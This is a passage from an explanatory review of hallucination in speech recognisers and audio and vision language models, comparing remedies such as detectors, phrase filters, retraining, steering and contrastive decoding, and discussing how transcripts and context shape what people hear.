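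On LibriSpeech audiobooks, WhisperX rejected no recordings. Its word error rate was lower than that of OpenAI's software, at 2.67 against 4.06 per cent on the clean recordings and 4.74 against 5.87 per cent on the harder ones. WhisperX also divides the audio differently, so the detector may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a good detector seems to cause almost no loss of accuracy on clear speech. It can't stop a recogniser from inventing words while somebody is talking, as happened in the HALAS earnings calls.

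### Deleting known phrases

Barański and colleagues built a phrase filter that first collapses loops, then deletes any stock phrase on their list, the Bag of Hallucinations. To qualify for the list, a phrase had to appear more than four times in Whisper's output over non-speech audio and be unusual in English, with a log-probability below −10 in a separate language model.

The list includes "thanks for watching", which scored −13.3, but not "thank you", which scored −9.2. The filter therefore keeps every "thank you", whether real or invented, and "thank you" was Whisper's most common hallucination over noise. It would also delete "thanks for watching" from a video's captions when the presenter really said it.

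The best list of phrases to delete depends on the recordings. Barański and colleagues suggest that someone transcribing a physician could delete anything beginning "subtitles by" without further checks. For phrases that are riskier to delete, they propose checking with a forced aligner whether the phrase fits the sound, which requires running a second model over the audio.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found much less benefit from a filter of this kind. Their filter lowered the share of UrbanSound8K clips that produced text from 76.1 to only 75.4 per cent. They built their list from 1,200 clips, while Barański and colleagues used more than 300,000. Whisper's most common output over city noise is also "so", which is hard to delete safely. The two tests also measure different things. Removing a long loop from a padded recording can greatly reduce the word error rate, while a noise clip counts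 as a failure until every word is gone.

### Retraining three attention heads

Filters and detectors leave the recogniser unchanged. Wang and colleagues instead retrained the decoder heads that their earlier tests had linked most strongly to invented text (heads 1, 6 and 11 in every layer). They froze the rest of large-v3 and used 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts as training data.

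After five passes through this material, the model produced text for 15.51 per cent of the UrbanSound8K clips, down from 99.97 per cent. Outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. The word error rate rose only from 2.12 to 2.19 per cent on clean audiobooks and from 4.07 to 4.13 per cent on the harder ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried training the whole decoder on the same material. After three passes, it produced text for only 0.01 per cent of the noise clips, but its word error rate on audiobooks was 100 per cent. A recogniser that returned an empty transcript for every recording would get the same rate, because every spoken word would count as a deletion. Training only three heads prevented such a high error rate on audiobooks, the only speech they tested.

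### Steering through a sparse autoencoder

Aparin and colleagues changed the output of Whisper's encoder while the model was running, without changing its parameters. Large-v3's encoder represents each moment of sound as a vector of 1,280 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because each one helps represent many features of the sound.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts such a vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, then reconstructs the original vector from the list. Here the list has 10,240 entries, of which 50 are nonzero at a time. Researchers hope each entry will correspond to one recognisable feature.

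Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from these entries which noise clips would get past Whisper's own filter. They picked the entries with the most influence on the prediction, ten in the case of large-v3, and shifted each one away from hallucination:

new value = old value ± α × the entry's average value

The sign depends on whether the entry makes hallucination less or more likely, and α sets the strength. The autoencoder then turns the altered list back into a vector, which replaces the original.

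Steering layers 26 and 32 reduced the share of noise clips that passed Whisper's filter as speech from 86.9 to 27.3 per cent, but it raised the word error rate from 2.11 to 3.70 per cent on clean audiobooks and from 4.02 to 7.58 per cent on harder ones. Steering only the last layer, 32, reduced the share of clips almost as much, to 29.0 per cent, and raised the word error rates less, to 2.38 and 4.87 per cent.

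Accuracy fell far more on Chinese speech. Aparin and colleagues measured it by character error rate, which counts errors in characters instead of words. With both layers steered, the rate rose from 9.3 to 59.9 per cent on one collection and from 10.5 to 66.2 per cent on another. They suggest that the autoencoder had not learned from Chinese speech. Even without steering, passing the encoder's vectors through it roughly doubled the Chinese error rate on average across the layers.

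### Removing a "hallucination space"

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (September 2026) altered Whisper's decoder instead. They collected the decoder's internal states for two groups of non-speech clips: those for which Whisper produced text and those it correctly rejected. They paired clips across the groups, subtracted one state from the other, and found the few directions along which the groups differed most. For large-v3, they used four directions at layer 28.

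During transcription, the software removes the part of each decoder state that lies along these directions. If h is the state and B holds the directions, the new state is:

h′ = h − α (h Bᵀ) B

Setting α to 1, the value used for large-v3, removes that part completely. This raises the no-speech probability, so Whisper's ordinary filter discards more of the invented text.

When applied to every recording, the method also made the filter discard 10.5 per cent of clean audiobook recordings. A gated version first runs Whisper normally and applies the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. This version discarded 2.9 per cent of the clean recordings and raised the word error rate by 2.1 percentage points, so most of the added errors probably come from whole utterances being discarded. The smaller Whisper medium lost more, with its gated version discarding 10.0 per cent of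 the harder audiobook recordings.

The table compares the three methods on large-v3.

| Method | UrbanSound8K clips with text | Word error rate, clean audiobooks | Word error rate, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads retrained | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
| Steering, last layer | 96.0% → 30.7% | 2.11% → 2.38% | 4.02% → 4.87% |
| Steering, two layers | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |
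| Projection, gated | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |
| Projection, always on | 76.1% → 0.9% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 5.87% → 13.13% |

The studies count failures differently and report different starting error rates on the same audiobooks, so the changes each remedy produced are more comparable than the absolute rates. Retraining the three heads did the least damage to speech transcription, and projection removed the most text. Neither has a clear advantage over WhisperX's detector, which removed nearly as much text as gated projection without discarding any audiobook recordings. Changing the model makes more sense where a separate detector is impractical.

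### Training on noise and on the same phrases spoken aloud

Training on empty transcripts can make a model write less without teaching it to recognise when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli cites Mesolitica's retrained version of Whisper turbo, which wrote words for far fewer noise clips than the original did. But it correctly transcribed only 41.1 per cent of a set of short spoken phrases, compared with 68.0 per cent for the original, and returned nothing for 58.0 per cent of clips containing repeated speech.

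He argues that if the training material includes music with an empty transcript, it should also include someone saying "thank you for watching", with those words as the transcript. The model then has to use the sound to tell the two apart.

To make such examples, Zolkepli merged public lists of phrases that recognisers invent, which gave him 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Most had appeared only once and were garbled fragments, so he kept the 3,882 that had appeared at least twice. He used speech synthesisers to turn these into audio clips and discarded the clips that a recogniser could not transcribe accurately enough. This left 22,845 clips for training and 6,267 for testing.

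Zolkepli then retrained large-v3 in 33 different ways, twice each. The first version in each pair used clips from a collection of 36,183, mostly noise and music with empty transcripts, plus some Malay speech and repeated phrases. The second used the same collection with the synthetic phrases added, which reduced the share of empty transcripts from 77 to 47 per cent. Every run used 16,000 clips, so the second version had fewer examples where the correct output was no text.

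The versions with spoken phrases wrote words for fewer recordings that contained no voice in 31 of the 33 pairs, with a median difference of 11.8 percentage points. They also recovered more spoken phrases in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points.

In two pairs, the version without spoken phrases invented fewer words, but this had a drawback. Both pairs used adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that a developer trains without changing the original model.

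| Version of large-v3 | Voice-free recordings with words | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English audiobooks | Average character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Smaller adapter, no spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Smaller adapter, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Larger adapter, no spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
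| Larger adapter, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

In the experiment, the model that wrote words on the fewest voice-free recordings, 7.1 per cent of them, also missed about seven in ten phrases in the speech test. A test that used only voice-free recordings would rank this model first, and would give a perfect score to a broken recogniser that never wrote anything.

Adding a test on English audiobooks doesn't fully solve this. The two versions with the smaller adapter have the same English error rate, so a developer who looked only at noise and audiobooks would choose the one that wrote words on 15.0 per cent of voice-free recordings, even though it missed almost half of the spoken phrases. The loss probably doesn't show up on audiobooks because their sentences are long and clear, while the synthetic phrases are typically two words long. Wang and colleagues, and Abbasihafshejani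 and Jadliwala, tested their methods only on noise and English audiobooks, so they could have overlooked a similar loss.

Zolkepli considers the smaller adapter with spoken phrases the best of his models. It cut the share of room-tone clips transcribed with words from 61.9 per cent (26 clips) to 2.4 per cent (one clip). It still invented text for 47.8 per cent of voice-free recordings, but that rate would probably be lower on ordinary noise, since most of those recordings were chosen from known failures of the original model. The larger adapter is arguably as good a choice for someone who cares most about invented text, since it halves the rate on voice-free recordings, though its English error rate is slightly higher.

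The gain in phrase recovery may be partly an artefact of the test, because the test phrases came from the same speech synthesisers as the training phrases. Zolkepli acknowledges that a model may learn something about the synthesiser as well as the words. A test with human speakers would be more convincing. The added phrases also did not reduce loops on the voice-free recordings, where loops were already rare.

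Every retrained version did worse than the original in other languages. For Zolkepli's preferred model, the average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 per cent, though English accuracy barely changed. Spoken phrases limited this damage in 31 of the 33 pairs, but didn't prevent it. The average gives a lot of weight to languages such as Amharic and Khmer, which Whisper could hardly transcribe before retraining, so it doesn't show how much accuracy fell for a typical language. Zolkepli suggests that longer training might reduce the damage.

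### Whose speech disappears

A detector, or a model adjusted to output less text, is most likely to discard speech that differs from the speech its developers used. The Chinese results for steering are one example. Speech from people with weak, breathy or interrupted voices is another, and there is direct evidence that voice activity detectors fail on it.

In *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset*, Jiang, Tobin and colleagues (2024) ran a speech detector on 825,000 recordings from Project Euphonia, Google's effort to improve recognition of disordered speech. The detector marked about 8,000 as containing no speech. Speech-language pathologists listened to 596 of these and found speech in 47.7 per cent. The error was most common for people whose larynx had been removed and people with vocal cord paralysis, multiple sclerosis or Down syndrome.

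If that sample is representative, the detector wrongly rejected only about 0.5 per cent of the whole collection. But the rate was much higher for some speakers. Jiang and colleagues selected 20 people with the conditions that the detector handled worst. Of their 32,000 recordings, the detector would have rejected about 4,000, or one in eight, while a different detector would have rejected about 500. The researchers decided not to use any detector when preparing their data.

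People who stutter face a related problem with voice assistants, which can cut them off by misjudging when they have finished speaking. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, tested an Apple system set to cut off 3 per cent of utterances from the general population. It cut off 23.8 per cent of utterances from 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, and more than half for seven of them. Requiring stronger evidence that the speaker had finished reduced the rate to 4.8 per cent, but the assistant then took 1.2 seconds longer to respond. A stricter setting reduced it to 2.5 per cent, with 1.7 seconds of extra delay. Software that transcribes a finished recording doesn't need to respond quickly, so it can wait through a speaker's pauses.

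Pauses may also carry information. In *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that identifies types of stuttering. When a voice activity detector first deleted the apparent silence, the program's F1 for blocks, in which the speaker is stuck and often silent, fell by 12.0 percentage points. Adjusting the threshold reduced the loss to 3.6 points, compared with 2.1 when the researchers deleted the same amount of audio at random. Deleting a silent block removes no words from a transcript, so the loss matters more to a speech therapist than to someone making captions.

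Some speakers are at risk from both invented and deleted words. Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, built a recogniser for a Czech teenager who has a permanent opening in the windpipe and severe difficulty articulating words. Whisper large-v3 got no words right and inserted so many extra ones that its word error rate exceeded 100 per cent. Suppressing Whisper's wrong words would only have left an empty transcript.

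A standard detector could not reliably tell the teenager's voice from other sounds either. The researchers trained a simple one for this speaker alone, using 1,057 one-second clips. It reduced their personalised recogniser's average character error rate from 65.2 to 50.6 per cent. Marking the speech by hand reduced the rate to 44.4 per cent, so the personal detector's mistakes were still adding transcription errors. Many of those mistakes came from picking up the other person in the conversation.

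Software can also limit the harm by marking a doubtful stretch instead of deleting it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping rejected segments for a second transcription or for a person to check. Readers would then know that someone may have spoken there, and could listen to that part while the recording exists.

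## Do models that handle sound, images and text together make the same mistake?

An audio language model can transcribe speech, describe a recording or answer questions about it. An adapter converts the encoder's output into the form in which a large language model normally receives text. The language model has usually learned from far more text than a recogniser's decoder, so it has a richer prior. The user's question can also suggest what is in the recording, as when "How many times does the cat meow?" implies that there is a cat.

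A language model doesn't necessarily make plain transcription worse. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Qwen3-ASR inserted far fewer words than Whisper. But when asked whether a recording contained a particular sound, Qwen2-Audio often said yes when it didn't. In *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding*, Grace, Huo and Wang (2026) asked it 10,800 such questions. It answered "yes" to 90.4 per cent of them, although "yes" was correct for only half. Telling it to answer with exactly one word, yes or no, reduced the share of "yes" answers to 71.0 per cent and raised accuracy from 56.9 to 67.9 per cent.

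### Speech reported in silent clips

*MECAT* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to describe the speech in two clips that had no discernible speech. Twelve reported speech in at least one clip. The table paraphrases six models' answers.

| Model | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Someone says "I'm gonna be a daddy" | A man says "you" |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | A man says "Thank you" by a waterfall | A woman says "Thank you" |
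| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | No speech | No speech |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No speech | No speech |
| Gemini 3 Flash | A man speaks continuously | A man counts "uno, dos, tres" before a guitar plays |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No speech | A man delivers an urgent, hushed monologue |

Both Gemini 3 models did worse than their Gemini 2.5 predecessors, though two clips are too few to establish a trend. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall captioning score in the same benchmark, so a good average doesn't rule out this failure.

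The request for a caption "describing the speech content" may have contributed to the mistake, because it implied that the clips contained speech. The clips may also have contained faint sounds, since an automatic classifier had sorted them as silent. Faint sounds might justify a caption that mentions a hum, but not one that describes a man counting in Spanish.

### Questions with a false premise

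*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 3,000 clips, divided equally between speech, music and other sounds, and 12,000 open-ended questions. It uses "hallucination" more broadly than the term is used for transcripts, to mean any claim presented as fact without support from the audio or from outside sources.

Half of the questions contain a false premise about the clip. One asks how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell, and another asks about drum hits in a recording of a guitar. The other half ask for facts that aren't in the recording, such as which microphone someone used to record breaking glass. A model can pass if it corrects the premise or answers that it can't tell.

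A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged the answers using written descriptions of the clips. Its judgements matched human labels on 90.1 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Soi and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions on the same sample.

The table shows how often six of the ten models hallucinated. The first three rate columns cover only questions with a false premise about the clip.

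| Model | Speech | Other sounds | Music | All 12,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 37.2% | 50.6% | 56.8% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.5% | 62.6% | 73.6% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.9% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 29.4% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 53.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 48.5% | 69.4% | 77.7% | 64.2% |
| MiMo-Audio | 63.9% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 74.8% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August 2026, rarely accepted a false premise about speech but usually accepted one about music. All ten models tested hallucinated on more than half of the false-premise questions about music and other sounds. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words are explicit evidence a model can check a question against, while music and noises need more interpretation.

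Soi and colleagues designed every question to mislead, so these rates don't describe everyday use. They also don't isolate the effect of expectation. A model that counts drum hits in guitar music may have been misled by the question, or it may be bad at recognising percussive guitar playing. The judge had no access to the audio, so it might have failed a model for mentioning a real sound that the description left out.

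### Contrastive decoding

Comparing a word's probability with and without the audio can measure how much the audio supports that word, and can also guide what a model writes. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (Hsu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this use for audio language models. At each token, the software runs the model with and without the recording and favours tokens that the recording made more likely. On tests of whether a sound was present, this raised the F1 scores of three models by 0.046 to 0.428.

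Chang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TAD*, used a silent recording of the same length for the second run. They scored each token as follows:

new score = (1 + α) × real − α × silent

"Real" and "silent" are the token's scores in the two runs, before the model converts them to probabilities, and α sets the strength of the contrast. The formula can also be written as:

new score = real + α × (real − silent)

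The difference in brackets is the audio's contribution, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. In this made-up example, a user asks whether a recording contains a siren, and α is 1:

| Token | Real | Silent | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| No | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.0 |

Ordinary decoding picks "yes" because its score of 2.0 is higher than the 1.5 for "no". Contrastive decoding picks "no" because the recording lowered the score for "yes" and raised the score for "no". If these were the only two tokens, contrastive decoding would reduce the probability of "yes" from 62 to 27 per cent.

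Contrastive decoding doesn't remove the prior. If the silent run gives exactly what the model expects from the text alone, Bayes' rule turns the formula into:

new probability ∝ prior × (evidence from the audio)^(1 + α)

With α set to 1, the audio counts twice. In the siren example, the prior favours "yes" by 7.4 to 1 and the audio favours "no" by 4.5 to 1. Counting the audio once leaves "yes" ahead by 1.6 to 1, while counting it twice puts "no" ahead by 2.7 to 1.

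When the recording provides no evidence, counting it twice changes nothing. If the recording is itself completely silent, the two runs are identical and the formula returns the original score:

(1 + α) × silent − α × silent = silent

Contrastive decoding with a silent reference can help a model that gives too little weight to the audio, but it can't make the model report that the audio contains nothing. A model that reported "I'm gonna be a daddy" in a completely silent clip would therefore report it again.

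### A gate for weak evidence

Chang and colleagues partly address this with a gate on the first token of yes-or-no answers. For each run, they subtract the score for "no" from the score for "yes", and then measure how much the real recording increased this margin:

δ = (yes − no with the recording) − (yes − no with silence)

If δ is below 0.2, the software subtracts 2.5 from the score of every token that means "yes". Suppose the margin is 2.1 with the recording and 2.0 with silence. Ordinary contrastive decoding gives a margin of 2 × 2.1 − 2.0 = 2.2, so the answer is "yes". But δ is only 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1, so the gate lowers the margin to 2.2 − 2.5 = −0.3 and the answer becomes "no". The gate would also change the answer for a silent clip with a margin of 2.0, since δ would be zero.

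The gate can also reject a faint siren that is really there. When Qwen2-Audio was asked about sounds that were present, it correctly answered "yes" 92.0 per cent of the time with ordinary decoding and 84.4 per cent with the gate. When it was asked about absent sounds chosen at random, it correctly answered "no" 27 per cent of the time with ordinary decoding, about two thirds of the time with contrastive decoding, and 86 per cent with the gate.

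That is a good trade-off, but it was much less favourable when Chang and colleagues chose absent sounds that were harder to rule out. In their adversarial test, the gated method raised the share of correct "no" answers from 21.7 to 54.7 per cent, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 46.9 to 46.5 per cent. The model must therefore have lost about as many correct "yes" answers as it gained correct "no" answers, which means it answered "no" more often without getting better at telling which sounds were present.

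### What to compare the recording with

Other audio can replace silence as the reference. Grace and colleagues tried 105 alternatives, including noisy, filtered, shuffled and reversed versions of the recording. The best choice depended on the question and the model. For questions about whether a sound was present, removing the audio worked best with Qwen2-Audio and increased accuracy from 67.8 to 72.4 per cent. With Audio Flamingo 3, raising the pitch by two octaves worked slightly better than removing the audio.

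For questions about the order of sounds, the reversed recording was the best reference for both models, raising Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 74.7 to 81.4 per cent. A reversed recording contains much the same sounds in the opposite order, so the subtraction probably cancels what the two versions share and emphasises the order. None of the references helped much with questions about the attributes of sounds.

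Picking the best of 105 options after seeing the results makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new recordings. Grace and colleagues also trained a small network to choose among four references for each question. With this network, Qwen2-Audio reached 76.7 per cent accuracy on held-out questions about whether a sound was present.

Instructing the model to answer in one word gave much of the same benefit without a second run. With the original wording of those questions, this instruction raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.9 to 67.9 per cent. Contrastive decoding alone, which needs a second run without audio, raised it to 70.9 per cent, and using both gave 72.4 per cent.

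### Where contrast helps

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) compared four forms of contrastive decoding on three models. The two best forms used either no audio or a noisy copy of the recording as the reference. The table gives accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. SAKURA tests recognition of animals, emotions, speakers' gender and languages, and MMAU tests more complex reasoning about audio.

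| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | Contrast with no audio | Contrast with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | SAKURA | 69.6% | 82.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAU | 67.8% | 71.6% | 70.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | SAKURA | 75.0% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | MMAU | 62.1% | 59.2% | 64.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | SAKURA | 74.2% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | MMAU | 75.0% | 73.9% | 72.8% |

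Only Qwen2.5-Omni improved greatly, and Lin and colleagues traced this to the kinds of mistakes it made. About two thirds of its wrong answers were false claims that there was no audio, acknowledged guesses or refusals. Contrastive decoding corrected 41 per cent of the false claims and 34 per cent of the guesses and refusals. It corrected only about a fifth of the wrong answers that were stated confidently or supported with reasons, and almost all of the other two models' mistakes were of these kinds.

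The run without audio often gave high scores to "Hmm" or "Sorry" as the first word, so subtracting its scores made such openings less likely. Much of Qwen2.5-Omni's gain therefore came from getting it to answer at all. This helps when the recording contains the answer, but when it contains nothing relevant, "Sorry, I can't hear that" may be the right reply.

MISHAP-Bench gives credit for such replies, and its results look quite different. Contrast with no audio reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's overall hallucination rate only from 36.1 to 35.9 per cent, while Audio Flamingo 3's fell from 64.2 to 48.9 per cent. The tests also differ in other ways, so the treatment of refusals may explain only part of the difference.

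Soi and colleagues tried the method on eight models, and it lowered the overall rate for all of them. The largest fall was for MiMo-Audio, from 74.8 to 56.0 per cent. Every model also accepted fewer false premises about speech, but Qwen2.5-Omni accepted more about other sounds, rising from 50.6 to 64.4 per cent.

To save computation, one version applied the contrast only when the model was uncertain. Its second run kept the audio but added the instruction "Ignore Audio". This version raised the overall hallucination rate in six of the eight models and lowered it in only one. A model can be confident in something it invented, so uncertainty is a poor signal for when to apply the contrast.

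### Words that are both expected and spoken

Contrastive decoding can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, the three models kept 91 to 94 per cent of their originally correct answers.

A word that is both expected and clearly spoken is at particular risk, because its probability has little room to rise. Take "bowl" after "In a large mixing" again, with its probability of 0.90 with the recording and 0.85 without it. Suppose that "bold" has a probability of 0.03 with the recording and 0.0005 without it. With α at 1, the new weight of each word is its probability with the recording, squared, divided by its probability without it:

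bowl: 0.90² / 0.85 = 0.95

bold: 0.03² / 0.0005 = 1.8

The software writes "bold", although the model gave "bowl" 30 times the probability when it had the recording. A small error in the estimate of 0.0005 would also change the result a lot. A common safeguard discards any word that, in the run with the real recording, is less than a tenth as likely as the top choice. This would rule out "bold", since 0.03 is below 0.09. Lin et al. and Soi et al. applied this rule when the reference was a noisy recording, but not when they removed the audio.

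All these experiments involve questions about recordings, so they don't show whether contrastive decoding would improve a plain transcript. The risk to expected words would probably matter more in transcription, because many words in ordinary speech are predictable.

A silent reference could also make a recogniser keep writing over the noise at the end of a recording. Some recognisers give a high probability to ending the text when they receive silence, so subtracting that run's scores would discourage them from stopping. A trial on transcripts would need to count deleted and altered words as well as invented ones. The method would still require two runs of the model for every token.

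### Answers about images that aren't there

Models that accept images make a closely related mistake when they describe images they haven't been given. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture is visible in an X-ray, and sent them without any image to models including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in AI evaluations, most did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

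Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images without attaching any. They made 200 requests for each of five kinds of image, including a brain scan, a heart tracing and a photograph of skin. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and the common ones included heart attack and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model could diagnose cancer without mentioning that it had received no image.

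A model can also answer a question about an image correctly without being given the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81 per cent with the images and 45 per cent without them, while random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed the leading image models and the radiologists. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image, just as a low word error rate is weak evidence that a recogniser relied on the sound.

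When a model is given an image, its answer alone doesn't show whether it used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers with and without the image, as researchers do with audio. The way researchers remove the image also affects the model's score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on most categories of question than when they left the image out without comment.

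Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in their average training penalty is:

penalty ignoring the image − penalty using the image = I(answer; image | question)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. It equals the average of the same log-ratio that measures the audio's contribution to a word. If most of the answers can be predicted from the questions, training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the images. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns how to handle them. Whisper's training had a similar but less complete gap.

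The remedy is also similar. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to answer each question when shown the right image, and to decline when the image was blank, unrelated, or wrong but of the same kind. Across ten base models, the share of blank or wrong images that led to unsupported answers fell from 45.0–88.2 per cent to 2.9–18.1 per cent. Teaching models to refuse in general did not have this effect, so the contrast between right and wrong images seems to matter, much as the contrast between noise and spoken phrases did in Zolkepli's retraining of Whisper.

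This method also lost some valid output. Ahmed and colleagues trained one model four times with different random starting points, and it wrongly declined between 3.5 and 25.0 per cent of valid images. A hospital could hardly rely on a method whose rate of false refusals varied that much between training runs.

Some cases are easier to handle with images than with sound. Software can check whether an image is attached before it calls the model, but a recording usually mixes speech with silence, so software has to find the silent stretches within it. After training, the models in this study no longer gave unsupported answers about blank images. Their remaining failures mostly involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A check for a missing file would not catch these, and the answer could look like a normal report.

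## When should context be allowed to decide a word?

Suppose a doctor dictates a dose and a noise covers part of the number, so that the recording fits "fifteen" and "fifty" equally well. Doctors prescribing this drug say "fifteen" nine times as often as "fifty", so by Bayes' rule "fifteen" has a probability of 90 per cent. A recogniser that always wrote "fifteen" would be wrong in about 100 of 1,000 such recordings, while one that ignored context and picked between the two at random would be wrong in about 500.

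A recogniser can only use context to choose between words that sound identical, such as "flour" and "flower". In *HearInContext*, Gao, Tian and Suo (2026) gave recognisers synthetic recordings of such words along with an AI assistant's earlier replies in the same conversation. Without the replies, Qwen3-ASR wrote the intended English word 44.0 per cent of the time. Replies that suggested the meaning without using the word, such as a discussion of baking, raised the rate to 73.7 per cent. Replies that contained the word raised it to 90.8 per cent, and unrelated replies lowered it to 41.4 per cent. The replies never favoured the wrong word, so the test can't show how often misleading context would cause an error.

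### Hearing a sound that isn't there

People also use context to fill in missing speech, often without noticing. In 1970, the psychologist Richard Warren played listeners the sentence "The state governors met with their respective legislatures convening in the capital city". He had replaced the first "s" in "legislatures", along with parts of the neighbouring sounds, with a cough. According to *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners*, the listeners reported that every speech sound was present and could not say exactly where the cough occurred. *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer’s disease and semantic dementia* explains that when Warren left a silent gap instead, they could locate it accurately.

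Psychologists call this effect phonemic restoration. A phoneme is one of the basic speech sounds of a language, and listeners' expectations influence which one they restore. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* gives the example of a word ending in "-ask" whose start is covered by noise. Context can lead people to hear "mask" or "task", even when the context comes after the noise.

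The guess seems to become part of what people hear. *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* used recordings from the brain's surface and found that the auditory cortex represented the missing sound as if it had been there. Earlier activity in the left frontal cortex predicted which word participants would report.

Restoration is useful when noise covers parts of speech. *Effect of Speech Degradation on Top-Down Repair* describes experiments in which people understood interrupted speech better after researchers filled the silent gaps with loud noise. Some of that benefit may come from the noise hiding abrupt stops and starts that listeners might mistake for speech cues. The drawback is that Warren's listeners could not tell which sound was missing, and someone reading "fifteen" in a transcript can't tell either.

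### Counting the same expectation twice

In the dose example, the recogniser writes "fifteen" with a confidence of 90 per cent. A reader who knows how doctors prescribe the drug already expects "fifteen" by 9 to 1. If the reader treats the transcript as fresh evidence, also worth 9 to 1, the odds multiply:

9/1 × 9/1 = 81/1

The reader now thinks the chance that the doctor said "fifty" is about 1.2 per cent, although it is still 10 per cent. The recogniser would have written "fifteen" whichever number the doctor said, so the transcript should not change the odds:

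P("fifteen" in transcript | doctor said "fifteen") / P("fifteen" in transcript | doctor said "fifty") = 1

This argument assumes that the reader and the recogniser rely on the same context. If the reader knows nothing about the drug, the context the recogniser used is new to them, and they should move from even odds to 9 to 1 in favour of "fifteen". If they have a separate reason to expect the lower dose, such as the patient's kidney disease, and that reason alone favours "fifteen" by 9 to 1, then 81 to 1 is correct.

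The reader may also know everything the recogniser does and more. Suppose the patient has taken 50 milligrams for years, so that "fifty" is nine times as likely given everything the reader knows. The reader should then ignore the transcript and keep to those odds. Treating the transcript as fresh evidence would wrongly bring the odds back to even. In practice, a doctor and a medical recogniser probably share some of their context, so the right answer often lies between these cases.

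The recogniser's score isn't enough to decide when context should determine a word, because it combines sound and context in one number. Readers need to know how much the audio contributed, so that they don't count context twice when they add their own expectations.

### How a transcript changes what people hear

Listening to the recording may not solve the problem, because research on criminal evidence suggests that a transcript can influence what people hear. In Australia, police may give juries transcripts of unclear covert recordings. In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2018) played one minute of such a recording from a murder trial to 76 native English speakers. They first wrote down what they heard without any help. Fraser then asked each person to find one of two phrases in the recording, and most chose to transcribe the recording again afterwards.

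| Suggested phrase | Wrote it before the suggestion | Reported hearing it in the expected place | Wrote it there afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 | 24 of 30 |
| "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 | 7 of 31 |

Fraser made up the bank account phrase to fit the sound loosely. The other phrase came from the police transcript and helped secure a guilty verdict, although earlier research had found it inaccurate. Listening a second time explains only a little of the change, since just 4 of the 31 people in the "pact" group wrote "Adelaide bank account" on their second attempt.

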